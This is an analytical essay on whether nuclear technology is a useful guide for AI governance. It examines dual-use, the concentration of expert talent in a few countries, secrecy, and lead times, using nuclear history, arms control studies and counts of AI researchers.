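# Nuclear technology and AI: concentrated talent, closed development and the incentive to build alone

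## The comparison between nuclear technology and AI, and how to test it

Nuclear technology releases energy by splitting atoms, slowly in a power reactor or almost at once in a bomb. Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought, and today's leading systems learn to do it from enormous amounts of data. The two have little in common as engineering. People compare them because both are powerful, have civilian and military uses, and are sought by rival great powers.

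The comparison already shapes policy proposals. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, recall that António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, suggested an AI version of the commission that regulates American reactors. Klyman and Piliero think the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities. Kritski and Almeida (2026) wrote *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* after American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026. They rank AI with the nuclear weapons of the Cold War in importance but call it a fundamentally different challenge.

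A narrower version of the comparison, which is easier to test, is that nuclear technology and advanced AI share three features that affect control by agreement: the experts are concentrated in a few countries, the work is done in secret with little public debate, and whoever has the technology first may gain a large advantage. Anyone deciding how far nuclear experience is a guide to AI needs to know whether these similarities are real and whether they are close enough for the lessons to apply. Judging that requires some knowledge of how people make bombs and AI models.

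### What a bomb requires

A nuclear bomb works by fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Material that can sustain this chain reaction is called fissile, and the fissile material in a bomb is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The builder also needs enough of it in one place, an amount called the critical mass.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a primer from an American advocacy group, names the shortage of weapon-usable material as the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. One of the two ways to get this material is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the variant needed for a bomb, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically. An enrichment plant separates the two, at great expense, until the share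 of uranium-235 is high enough. Power reactors typically use fuel with 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235. Weapons builders usually want 90 percent or more, though anything from 20 percent up can work if there is enough of it and the designers are skilled.

The other way is to make plutonium in a reactor, where uranium absorbs neutrons and some of it turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then extracts the plutonium from the spent fuel chemically, which is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements. But spent fuel is so radioactive that workers have to handle it by remote control behind heavy shielding.

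The weapon itself comes last. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* explains that the Hiroshima bomb shot one piece of uranium into another, neither of them a critical mass alone. The Nagasaki bomb squeezed a sphere of plutonium from all sides. Each bomb of either kind needs its own fissile material, so a country's stock limits the size of its arsenal.

### What a frontier model requires

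Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building them requires compute (specialised chips and the calculation they perform), data, algorithms, and staff skilled enough to combine these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of development. Developers first collect and clean examples from across the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, while the training software adjusts the strength of the connections between the model's processing units. The model weights are the file of numbers that records these strengths. Post-training then refines the model for particular kinds of task, using less compute and much more human labour. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software and deploys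 it, either to customers or only to its own staff. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Klyman and Piliero, who are sceptical of the comparison on most points, grant that nuclear technology and AI are alike at the start of the process because both depend on finite physical inputs. A bomb requires enrichment or reprocessing, and a frontier model requires advanced chips. The likeness ends once the model is trained, because anyone who obtains the weights and enough chips can run it, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Owners of highly enriched uranium can take it out of circulation by diluting it into reactor fuel, but nobody can recall weights that a developer has released for download. Even without the weights, rivals can reproduce some of a model's capabilities through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's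 answers. This spreads existing capabilities without advancing the frontier.

Chips still matter somewhat after training, however. According to the same expert assessment, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when a model is used. A thief who has the weights but few chips therefore gets less out of the model than the original developer does.

### Agreements between rivals

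Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on developing, holding or using a military technology. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a study of how AI developers could support their claims about safety, treats it as a particularly difficult form of regulation because no higher authority can punish a state that breaks an agreement. Each side complies mainly because the other would otherwise stop complying. Verification is how the parties check each other's compliance. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous technology to more states or groups. A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses, which is the sense that matters for treaties. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also gives a wider sense that covers beneficial and harmful ends of any kind, which would include using a chatbot for fraud.

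Verification is less common in arms control than the fame of nuclear inspections suggests. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they provide. At the highest level, an independent body has access and can confirm what states declare. At lower levels, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports, or they only have a forum for raising concerns. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

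That 40 percent overstates how often states act on trust, because the parties to a treaty that does not provide for oversight can still watch each other closely. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives the example of the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which provided for no joint monitoring because intelligence services could tell a warship from a merchant ship by its guns and armour.

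Where states do need inspectors, an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also see things that would help an enemy in war. In their 2020 article on why arms control is so rare, Coe and Vaynman regard this trade-off as a primary cause of its failure. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI that surpasses humans, adopts their argument.

With these terms in hand, it is easier to see why the three features matter:

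- Few developers means few parties to an agreement. There are fewer governments to satisfy and fewer programmes to watch, and a breach has fewer bystanders to tempt.
- Closed work means uncertainty about compliance. A rival that has stopped building and a rival that has moved the work out of sight can look the same from abroad.
- A large advantage means a high reward for cheating. If even a short head start is worth a great deal, verification has to be fast as well as accurate.

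Secrecy and a large advantage make each other worse. Concentrated talent, however, makes negotiation easier, so it is a little odd to list it as an obstacle. It is one only if the few who hold the talent use their position in ways that hinder agreement, for instance if they would rather keep that position than bargain it away.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that try to draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic indexes, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, which she defines broadly enough to include Cold War strategy. She excluded works that discussed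 the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in any depth, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing agreements to particular AI applications.

The 43 fall into four problem areas. Some study the early years of a transformative technology, such as the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret before any bomb existed. Others deal with international security and strategy, including races and deterrence. Many look at international institutions and agreements, especially the IAEA, which they most often cite as a model and most often criticise. The newest group deals with safety regulation within one country, where nuclear power and aviation offer working examples of licensing, incident reporting and liability.

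Hatz's main argument is a response to critics who say that nuclear technology and AI are too different for nuclear institutions to be worth copying. She finds that much of the literature uses the comparison in ways that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. One use is to borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would perish, into a proposal to deter attempts at AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Another use is to draw warnings, for example from the failed American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. The comparison also widens the range of options, since statesmen once took seriously proposals that would ordinarily sound utopian.

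Hatz's defence, which does not require AI to resemble nuclear technology, is convincing for concepts and options. An idea borrowed from nuclear strategy can be useful for AI even if the two technologies differ, and a precedent for boldness is only a reason to consider bold options. But a warning such as "that plan failed, so a similar plan for AI would fail" is a prediction, and it holds only if whatever made the first plan fail is also present in the case of AI. Encouraging lessons also depend on likeness. Maas (2019), in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?*, argues from nuclear experience that organised communities of experts can set arms control in motion and that norms can slow proliferation. Both may well be true of AI, but they are claims about causes, so applying them to AI requires the two cases to be alike in the ways that matter to those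 causes.

Her selection rules would exclude most works that reject the comparison outright and recommend nothing, so the 43 she reviewed are good evidence of how people use the comparison but not of how often it misleads them.

### One history, and three questions

The main methodological difficulty is that there has been only one nuclear age. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the attempts at atomic control between 1944 and 1951, calls this the "n=1" problem. To some extent the whole period is a single observation, and one large shock to the decision-makers could have changed the outcome. The paper therefore advises against treating the outcome as the main evidence. The many moments along the way are better evidence, because historians can study how people received information, formed beliefs and made choices. This evidence is still biased,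 because historians know far more about Washington's deliberations than about Moscow's.

Another remedy is to add other weapons to the comparison. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares the world's responses to nuclear and chemical weapons. Vaynman and Volpe cover 24 military technologies, and Wan and colleagues cover 128 agreements. These larger sets help, but less than their size suggests, because the cases are not all independent. The 17 verified agreements of the 1990s, for example, came out of the same political moment, the end of the Cold War.

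Because there is so little history to draw on, people should ask three questions about any claimed similarity between nuclear technology and AI before basing a policy on it.

*Is the feature true of both technologies?* The answer can change over time. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed secrecy among the differences, because AI research was then more public and more widely held than nuclear research had been. The international experts' assessment of February 2026 reports that outsiders know little about how developers build most of the advanced models, and least about those used only inside the companies. The answer can also depend on which AI systems are compared, since what is true of frontier models may be false of AI in general.

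*Does the feature have the same cause in both technologies?* The cause determines how long the feature will last and what would remove it. Two technologies can both be secret, one because a government classifies the work and the other because companies guard their products from competitors. A treaty between governments applies directly to the classified work, but it applies to the companies' secrets only if the government can compel the companies to comply.

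*Does the feature have the same effect on agreements?* The same feature can help agreements in one setting and hinder them in another, and negotiators care about the effect.

### The test on one example: dual-use

The answer to the first question is yes for both technologies, since both are dual-use. This is among the similarities commonly cited in the work Hatz reviews, and it seems the safest of them. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives the example of a medical diagnosis model that could be adapted to sort casualties on a battlefield. Klyman and Piliero object that in nuclear technology a hard line separates peaceful from military work. A country can run power reactors without enriching to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, steps which they say have no peaceful purpose, and the United States has arrangements on roughly this basis with nearly 50 countries. This overstates the separation,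 because some power reactors burn fuel that contains plutonium, and the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that commercial enrichment plants can switch to making weapons material. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1963 American intelligence estimate which found the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". The line that Klyman and Piliero describe exists largely because countries promised not to cross it.

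Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, but for partly different reasons. Nuclear technology is dual-use because the same plants and materials can supply reactors or bombs until somebody builds a weapon. Inspectors can therefore track how much material enters and leaves a plant and how enriched it is. AI is dual-use because the finished product is general-purpose, and CNAS likens it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. A model has no enrichment level for inspectors to measure. Baker (2023) adds in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium release telltale particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and he sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

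On the effect, the two technologies come apart. Vaynman and Volpe argue that "dual-use" lumps together two separate properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the technology runs through the armed forces and the economy. Low distinguishability forces inspectors to look harder, and high integration makes it costlier to let them look. Crossing the two gives four situations, which their cases illustrate:

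| | Few uses | Many uses across forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: treaty limits, and at first no need for inspectors on the ground | Warships between the world wars: treaty limits, with each state relying on its own intelligence |
| Hard to tell | Nuclear material: treaty limits, with intrusive inspection of civilian plants | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

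Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but inspection was tolerable because the technology has few uses. In 1967, West German officials worried that Moscow would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. They raised no such fear about the rest of their defences, since an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about tanks or aircraft. Hickey places AI models in the worst cell of the table because their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and they are used nearly everywhere. *The Manhattan Trap* uses the same framework to conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

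So a similarity between nuclear technology and AI that seemed safe to rely on supports nearly the opposite conclusion once their contexts are considered. That conclusion about AI still calls for some caution, because only five of the 24 technologies fall in the table's worst cell. Vaynman and Volpe also excluded technologies that merely enhance other weapons, as much military AI does, so placing AI in the table extends their findings beyond the cases they tested.

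A technology can also move from one cell to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Washington therefore wanted extensive inspections, which Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, and the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could tell them apart, so Washington dropped its demand for inspectors and the two sides agreed on limits. For AI, Hickey thinks compute is the most promising ingredient to make distinguishable in this way, and Baker also looks to chips.

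## Why the expert talent sits in a few countries, and how to count it

Five powers tried to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War: the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. Only the United States had one before the war ended. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) treats their attempts as something of a natural experiment in what such a programme needs.

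The efforts differed enormously in size. Japan quickly put about 100 researchers on the problem in 1941. The Soviet Union demoted its project when Germany invaded, and in 1943 it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The American project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, almost one in every thousand Americans, and that year it used about 0.4 percent of the country's economic output. (Ord elsewhere puts the peak at a two-thousandth of output, but that does not fit his own budget figures.)

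The United States won the race to build the atomic bomb more because of its number of builders than its number of experts. Construction took up about two thirds of the Manhattan Project's working time. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the project separated uranium, received 60 percent of the money, and all the scientific work received 8 percent. Nobody kept a careful census of the scientists, but an estimate that Ord cites puts them at between 6,000 and 10,000.

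Ord divides the work into "grind", which can be done with money and less skilled labour, and "insight", which comes from a few very able people. The scientists were cheap to hire, but no country could have found many more of the best ones in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the end of the war, and other projects, such as radar, needed them too. The United States had many of them partly because it was a large country with well-funded universities, and partly because Hitler had forced many Jewish scientists to flee Europe, so Germany lost them to its enemies. Ord thinks the plutonium bomb probably would not have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky, three experts born in Europe.

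Even so, having the people was not enough. For three years a badly run committee led the American effort, and its head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied. Once the US government committed itself to the project, it spent more than 100 times as much in three years as it had in the previous three. A count of American physicists would have changed far less over those years than the country's capacity to build a bomb did.

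### Skill that documents do not convey

Experts also cluster because some of what they know is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn only through practice and contact with others and cannot fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that it is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. If all the designers retired without training successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and recreating them would be closer to inventing than to copying.

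Part of the two sociologists' evidence is that wartime physicists badly underestimated the job. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the argument, describes how the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff. The Soviet Union then took four years to copy the plutonium bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it, even though a spy had supplied a detailed description. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on it. When the sociologists interviewed American designers in the 1990s, they found that no more than a few dozen were fully experienced.

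A shortage of material may explain much of the Soviet Union's delay in copying the American bomb, which MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute partly to a lack of skill. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, and Ord reports that the stocks it found in Germany brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year. MacKenzie and Spinardi also say that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort. The delay is therefore weaker evidence that skill was scarce than it looks.

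An American experiment in the 1960s also counts against them. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design one from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had a design. They did get some help, because they could describe a test in writing and experienced designers would work out the result. They also never had to build the bomb, and building is where tacit knowledge should matter most.

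Iran's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, are a better test because engineers had to make them work. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how many of them went out of balance and turned to powder. Nobody had told the technicians to wear gloves, so they assembled the machines with bare hands, and traces of sweat and skin were enough to destroy a centrifuge spinning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. They found the cause by trial and error, and probably lost some weeks. That supports a more modest claim than uninvention, which is that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme down, but a determined one can learn. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis) adds that a programme needs not only physicists but also processing plants, money, materials specialists and institutions that can manage a huge construction project.

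### What happened when governments tried to hold on to experts

The best-known case of an expert changing sides is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. In the 1950s the FBI took away his security clearance over alleged communist ties, and the US government stopped him from leaving the country. Caltech records that the government lifted the ban in August 1955 in exchange for American pilots captured in the Korean War. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep Qian in the US, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Back in China, Qian led the development of the Dongfeng missiles, according to the Nuclear Museum.

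Qian was an expert on rockets, not warheads, so his case is about delivering nuclear weapons. But his route was common. Carrigan finds that nearly every state that built a bomb or came close sent some of its own scientists abroad for training and then brought them home. Five of South Africa's laboratory heads had trained at Argonne, an American laboratory. Successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work.

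That finding makes a major worry of the 1990s look partly misplaced. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills to whoever would pay. The National Academies repeatedly heard that a mid-level Russian researcher earned about $100 a month. So the United States and its partners set up science centres in Russia and Ukraine that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) judged that the Russian centre was improving international security.

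Later audits were more critical. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a report by the auditors of the US Congress, put American funding for the two centres at $227 million since 1994. It found that the State Department lacked complete information on how many senior weapons scientists there were or where they worked. In 2007 GAO examined 97 projects in a related programme and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists involved did not claim weapons experience. Some institutes said the money helped them recruit young scientists who might otherwise have moved to the West.

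The exodus to hostile states never happened, although Libya, North Korea and Pakistan all had weapons programmes at the time. The payments may have helped, but if Carrigan is right that such states prefer to train their own people, there was less demand for Soviet experts than Washington assumed. She points out that officials watched who was leaving Russia but did little to check who was arriving. As recently as 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

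### Why AI researchers gather in the same places

Expensive equipment matters for AI too, although companies buy most of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts notable models from a curated list. In 2025 companies working alone produced 87 of them and universities working alone produced one. Organisations in the United States contributed to 50, those in China to 30 and those in South Korea to 5. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released the most. Someone who wants to work on the largest models has only a handful of possible employers.

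Researchers also go where other researchers are. AI World looked up the affiliations of everyone with a paper at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and found that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape the field. The places that attract researchers can change. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) observe in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that China now has many opportunities to work at the forefront of AI, but had few five or ten years earlier. Yang Zhilin, for example, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

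It is harder to say how much tacit knowledge matters in AI, but the staff of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised its rivals in January 2025, give some indication. The Economist reported in March 2026 that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China, which suggests that American laboratories are not the only places where people can learn to build frontier models.

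In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart looked at a wider group, the 356 people named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. They could trace the careers of 271, of whom 145 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Eighty had spent some time at an American one, and these were on average the most cited. Of the 31 people named on all seven papers, ten had purely Chinese careers. Personal contact with American research probably helped DeepSeek, but China now has enough experienced people to train the next generation itself. Nuclear programmes also relied on foreign training at first and needed it less later.

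### The same researchers, counted by origin and by workplace

The most widely used count of AI talent starts from the NeurIPS conference. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed, treats researchers with accepted papers as roughly the top 20 percent of the field. It records where each earned a first degree, did graduate study and works now. The first degree stands in for birthplace, which the tracker does not record. MacroPolo covered the 2019 and 2022 conferences, and The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors.

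| Percentage of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29 | 47 | 50 |
| Working in China | 11 | 28 | 37 |
| Working in the United States | 59 | 42 | 32 |

In 2019 the leading country depended on whether people were counted by where they earned their first degree or by where they worked. Of the 675 people counted, 29 percent had earned their first degree in China and 20 percent in the United States. Many had left China for American universities and companies, and the United States led by more than five to one when the same people were counted by workplace. By 2025 China led on both counts, by about four to one on first degrees but only narrowly on workplaces.

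Counting by place of graduate study would give another result. Many researchers with Chinese first degrees earned their doctorates in the United States, and most foreigners who earn doctorates there stay to work. However, this route is becoming less common. Among authors with Chinese first degrees, the share working in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68 percent in 2025.

The count by workplace is the most useful of these for arms control, because it shows who could join a programme immediately. The count by first degree better shows how fragile a country's position is. About 35 percent of the 2025 authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, and the same share had an American one, so a break in migration would hurt the United States more than its workplace count suggests.

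People also count by ancestry, though this is of little use to a negotiator. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) took its headline from an entrepreneur's joke about the papers at a leading AI conference. He added Hong Kong, Singapore and Chinese-American researchers in the United States to the total for mainland China, though many of those people work for China's competitors. Even a count by country depends on how Hong Kong is classified, since China's share of the papers passes half only if Hong Kong's 7.7 percent is included.

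### What these counts leave out

A falling share need not mean a shrinking workforce. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 5,290 in 2025. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the contribution from American workplaces roughly doubled even as its share fell by almost half, and China's grew about twelvefold. The "top 20 percent" would also now cover far more people than it did in 2019. Among the top 2 percent in 2022, MacroPolo still found the United States well ahead as a place to work.

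A bigger problem is that experts don't all publish at the same rate. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while America's leading talent increasingly works at secretive companies. Something similar happened in nuclear physics in 1940, when prominent American physicists began to disappear from the journals. Anyone judging American strength by publications would have thought it was falling just as the bomb project was starting.

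Staff lists get closer to the people who matter, but they are patchy. The Economist found 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and 15 percent of them had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. According to a leaked list, half the researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" were from China. The proportions at these two American companies are very different, and neither is a safe guide to other companies.

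Some much larger counts leave out China. The AI Index gives the United States 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in 2025, followed by India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. It also says the United States has more AI talent than any other country. But Zeki, the company that supplied the data, identifies talent only outside China, so these figures cannot support that claim. The data firm Digital Science, whose figures The Economist quotes, says China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

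Counts of basic skills put yet another country, India, first. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) reports the AI Index's finding that more workers list AI skills on their profiles in India than in any other country. India also sends the most AI researchers abroad. *Talent in, talent out*, by the European think tank interface, separates AI-literate people from software and data specialists, and both from AI researchers and engineers. Without a division like this, someone who can use an AI model counts the same as someone who can build one.

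### Visas, suspicion and pay

Since 2018 the United States has made life harder for Chinese researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing visas, talk of banning Chinese students and a series of indictments, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Some engineers said that customs officers had searched their devices or those of people they knew. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China.

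China pays people to come back. The Economist reports that one recruitment scheme, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Recent returnees also told the paper about a strong job market, interesting work and being near family, though some complained of long hours and fierce competition.

Sheehan and Zhuang tested whether this had driven established researchers out of the United States. In 2025 they looked up the 100 authors from the 2019 sample who had first degrees from Chinese universities and had been working in the United States. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, and only ten had moved to Chinese ones.

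Johnston and Zegart draw a more pessimistic conclusion from DeepSeek's papers. Of the researchers on those papers who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China, and Johnston and Zegart take this as a sign that the United States has trouble keeping the people it trains. But DeepSeek is in China, so anyone on its papers is likely to have ended up there. The study would miss nearly everyone who trained in the United States and stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample has the opposite bias, because it starts with people who were still in the United States in 2019.

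The Economist's figures suggest that the change is mostly among newer researchers. Of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 percent had returned to China by 2019 and 28 percent by 2025. These returns and the growing number of researchers who never leave China weaken the American position more than departures of senior staff do.

The evidence on migration in general is mixed. The AI Index finds that America's net gain of AI authors and inventors, measured as a twelve-month average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Yet *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025), by the consultancy BCG, reports that the American share of highly skilled people moving between countries rose by 2.4 percentage points. These findings can both be true, because BCG counts millions of workers of all kinds and a country can take a larger share of a shrinking total.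 BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) found that moves across borders had fallen by 12 percent for AI specialists and by 19 percent for people with doctorates. BCG cites tighter migration rules, economic uncertainty and weak hiring as causes of the general slowdown in 2025, but its figures do not separate their effects.

### Is the talent really concentrated in the same way?

Top AI talent is concentrated in the United States and China. American and Chinese organisations employ about 69 percent of the 2025 conference authors, and most notable models come from those two countries. In both nuclear technology and AI, far fewer people have experience of full-scale work than understand the principles. The United States had a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapons designers in the 1990s, and only 31 people worked on every one of DeepSeek's main papers.

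Nuclear technology and AI are less alike below the level of top experts. A bomb design is little use without fissile material, but any capable programmer can adapt and run a released model. Many people have that level of skill, so the scarcity of frontier researchers helps somewhat in limiting who builds the most advanced models, but not in limiting who uses them.

The causes also differ. Governments directed the wartime projects and could order scientists to keep quiet or stay put. Most frontier AI researchers work for companies, and they can resign, join a competitor or start one. A state that wants to keep them can use visas, security rules and money. Qian's case suggests that suspicion and clumsy use of visa and security rules can send an expert to the country the state wanted to keep him from joining.

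Concentrated talent may make an agreement easier to reach, but limits on talent would be a poor basis for a treaty. Nobody agrees on whom to count, countries can train replacements, and the most important people increasingly do not publish. Each government may also rely on whichever count puts it ahead. American officials can point to elite researchers and leading companies, and Chinese officials can point to graduates and conference papers. Both governments may then expect to win a race that they would otherwise have negotiated to avoid.

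### When AI does part of the research

All these counts are based on the assumption that people do the research. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work.

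Simple arithmetic shows how a figure like that could affect a headcount. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work and the staff spend all their time on the rest. Total output is then 1/(1 − *s*) times what the staff would produce alone. With *s* at 26 percent, that is about 1.35, as if the company had a third more researchers. If every American researcher in the 2025 conference count had this boost and no Chinese researcher did, the American share of 32 would count as about 43, more than China's 37. In this example, a modest amount of automation is enough to reverse the ranking. It is not an estimate of the real balance, because one company's figure is not evidence about the others and China has capable models of its own.

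The formula can overstate the multiplier because it assumes that supervision takes no time and that the work AI leads is as valuable as the rest. But it leaves out the gain from work that people lead with AI's help. The multiplier rises steeply with the share of work AI leads, from 2 at 50 percent to 10 at 90 percent.

Whether AI makes experts more or less valuable depends on which part of the work it takes over. If it takes over mostly what Ord calls grind, the people with insight become more important, because each can direct far more work. The Manhattan Project's scientists were in that position, with a workforce of 125,000 to carry out their plans. If AI can supply the insight as well, research capacity depends mainly on compute, where Sheehan and Zhuang say the United States has a major edge over China. A country could then greatly expand its research without hiring anyone, and a rival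 tracking graduates, visas and conference papers would not see it happen.

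## Estimating how long a lead lasts

Lead time is how long the first developer of a technology stays ahead before a rival reaches the same capability. To estimate it, start with how the rival could get the knowledge. It could rediscover it, steal it, buy it, or receive it from an ally or an open publication. Then ask how long the rival would take to get the physical input, which means fissile material for a bomb and chips for an AI model. A rival that works on both at once finishes when the slower of the two is done, so roughly

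lead time = D + max(K, M)

Here K is the time the rival needs to get the knowledge by the quickest route, M is the time it needs to get the material, and D is how long it waits before trying in earnest. (D is negative if the rival started before the leader finished.) Theft therefore shortens a lead only if a lack of knowledge was holding the rival back.

K is hard to guess, even within one technology. Ord writes that after news of fission became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently saw that a chain reaction might be possible, within about a week of each other. But the American programme went two years without considering a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that works, until the British explained it. Anyone extrapolating from how quickly physicists saw the possibility of a chain reaction would have expected the Americans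 to work this out in days.

### What the first nuclear tests show

The dates of the first five countries' tests give these gaps:

| Country | First test | Years after the United States | Years after the previous country |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | 7.4 |
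| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | 4.7 |

The American nuclear monopoly lasted 4.1 years. The longer gaps before Britain, France and China got the bomb are poor measures of how hard it was to build, because they also depended on when each country committed to a bomb and how much foreign help it had. France did not commit itself until the 1950s. Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, so the British had to produce their own plutonium. China had help with its enrichment plant until the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers around 1960.

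The Soviet case is the most useful for estimating lead time, because Stalin wanted a bomb as fast as possible and had a great deal of stolen information. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the wartime spies and possible lessons for AI, reports that they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them independently supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb. The second copy mattered because the leaders of the Soviet project feared that the first might be an FBI trick, and they had reason to think they would be executed if the test failed. Other spies sent plant designs from Oak Ridge, reactor data from Canada and a tiny sample of uranium-235.

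The US government also gave some of the knowledge away. Days after Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, thought the report was safe to publish because it left out the most technical secrets. His critics replied that even a general outline would save a rival time, and the historian Michael Gordin thinks they were more right than wrong. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve, then filled many of the gaps with information from the spies.

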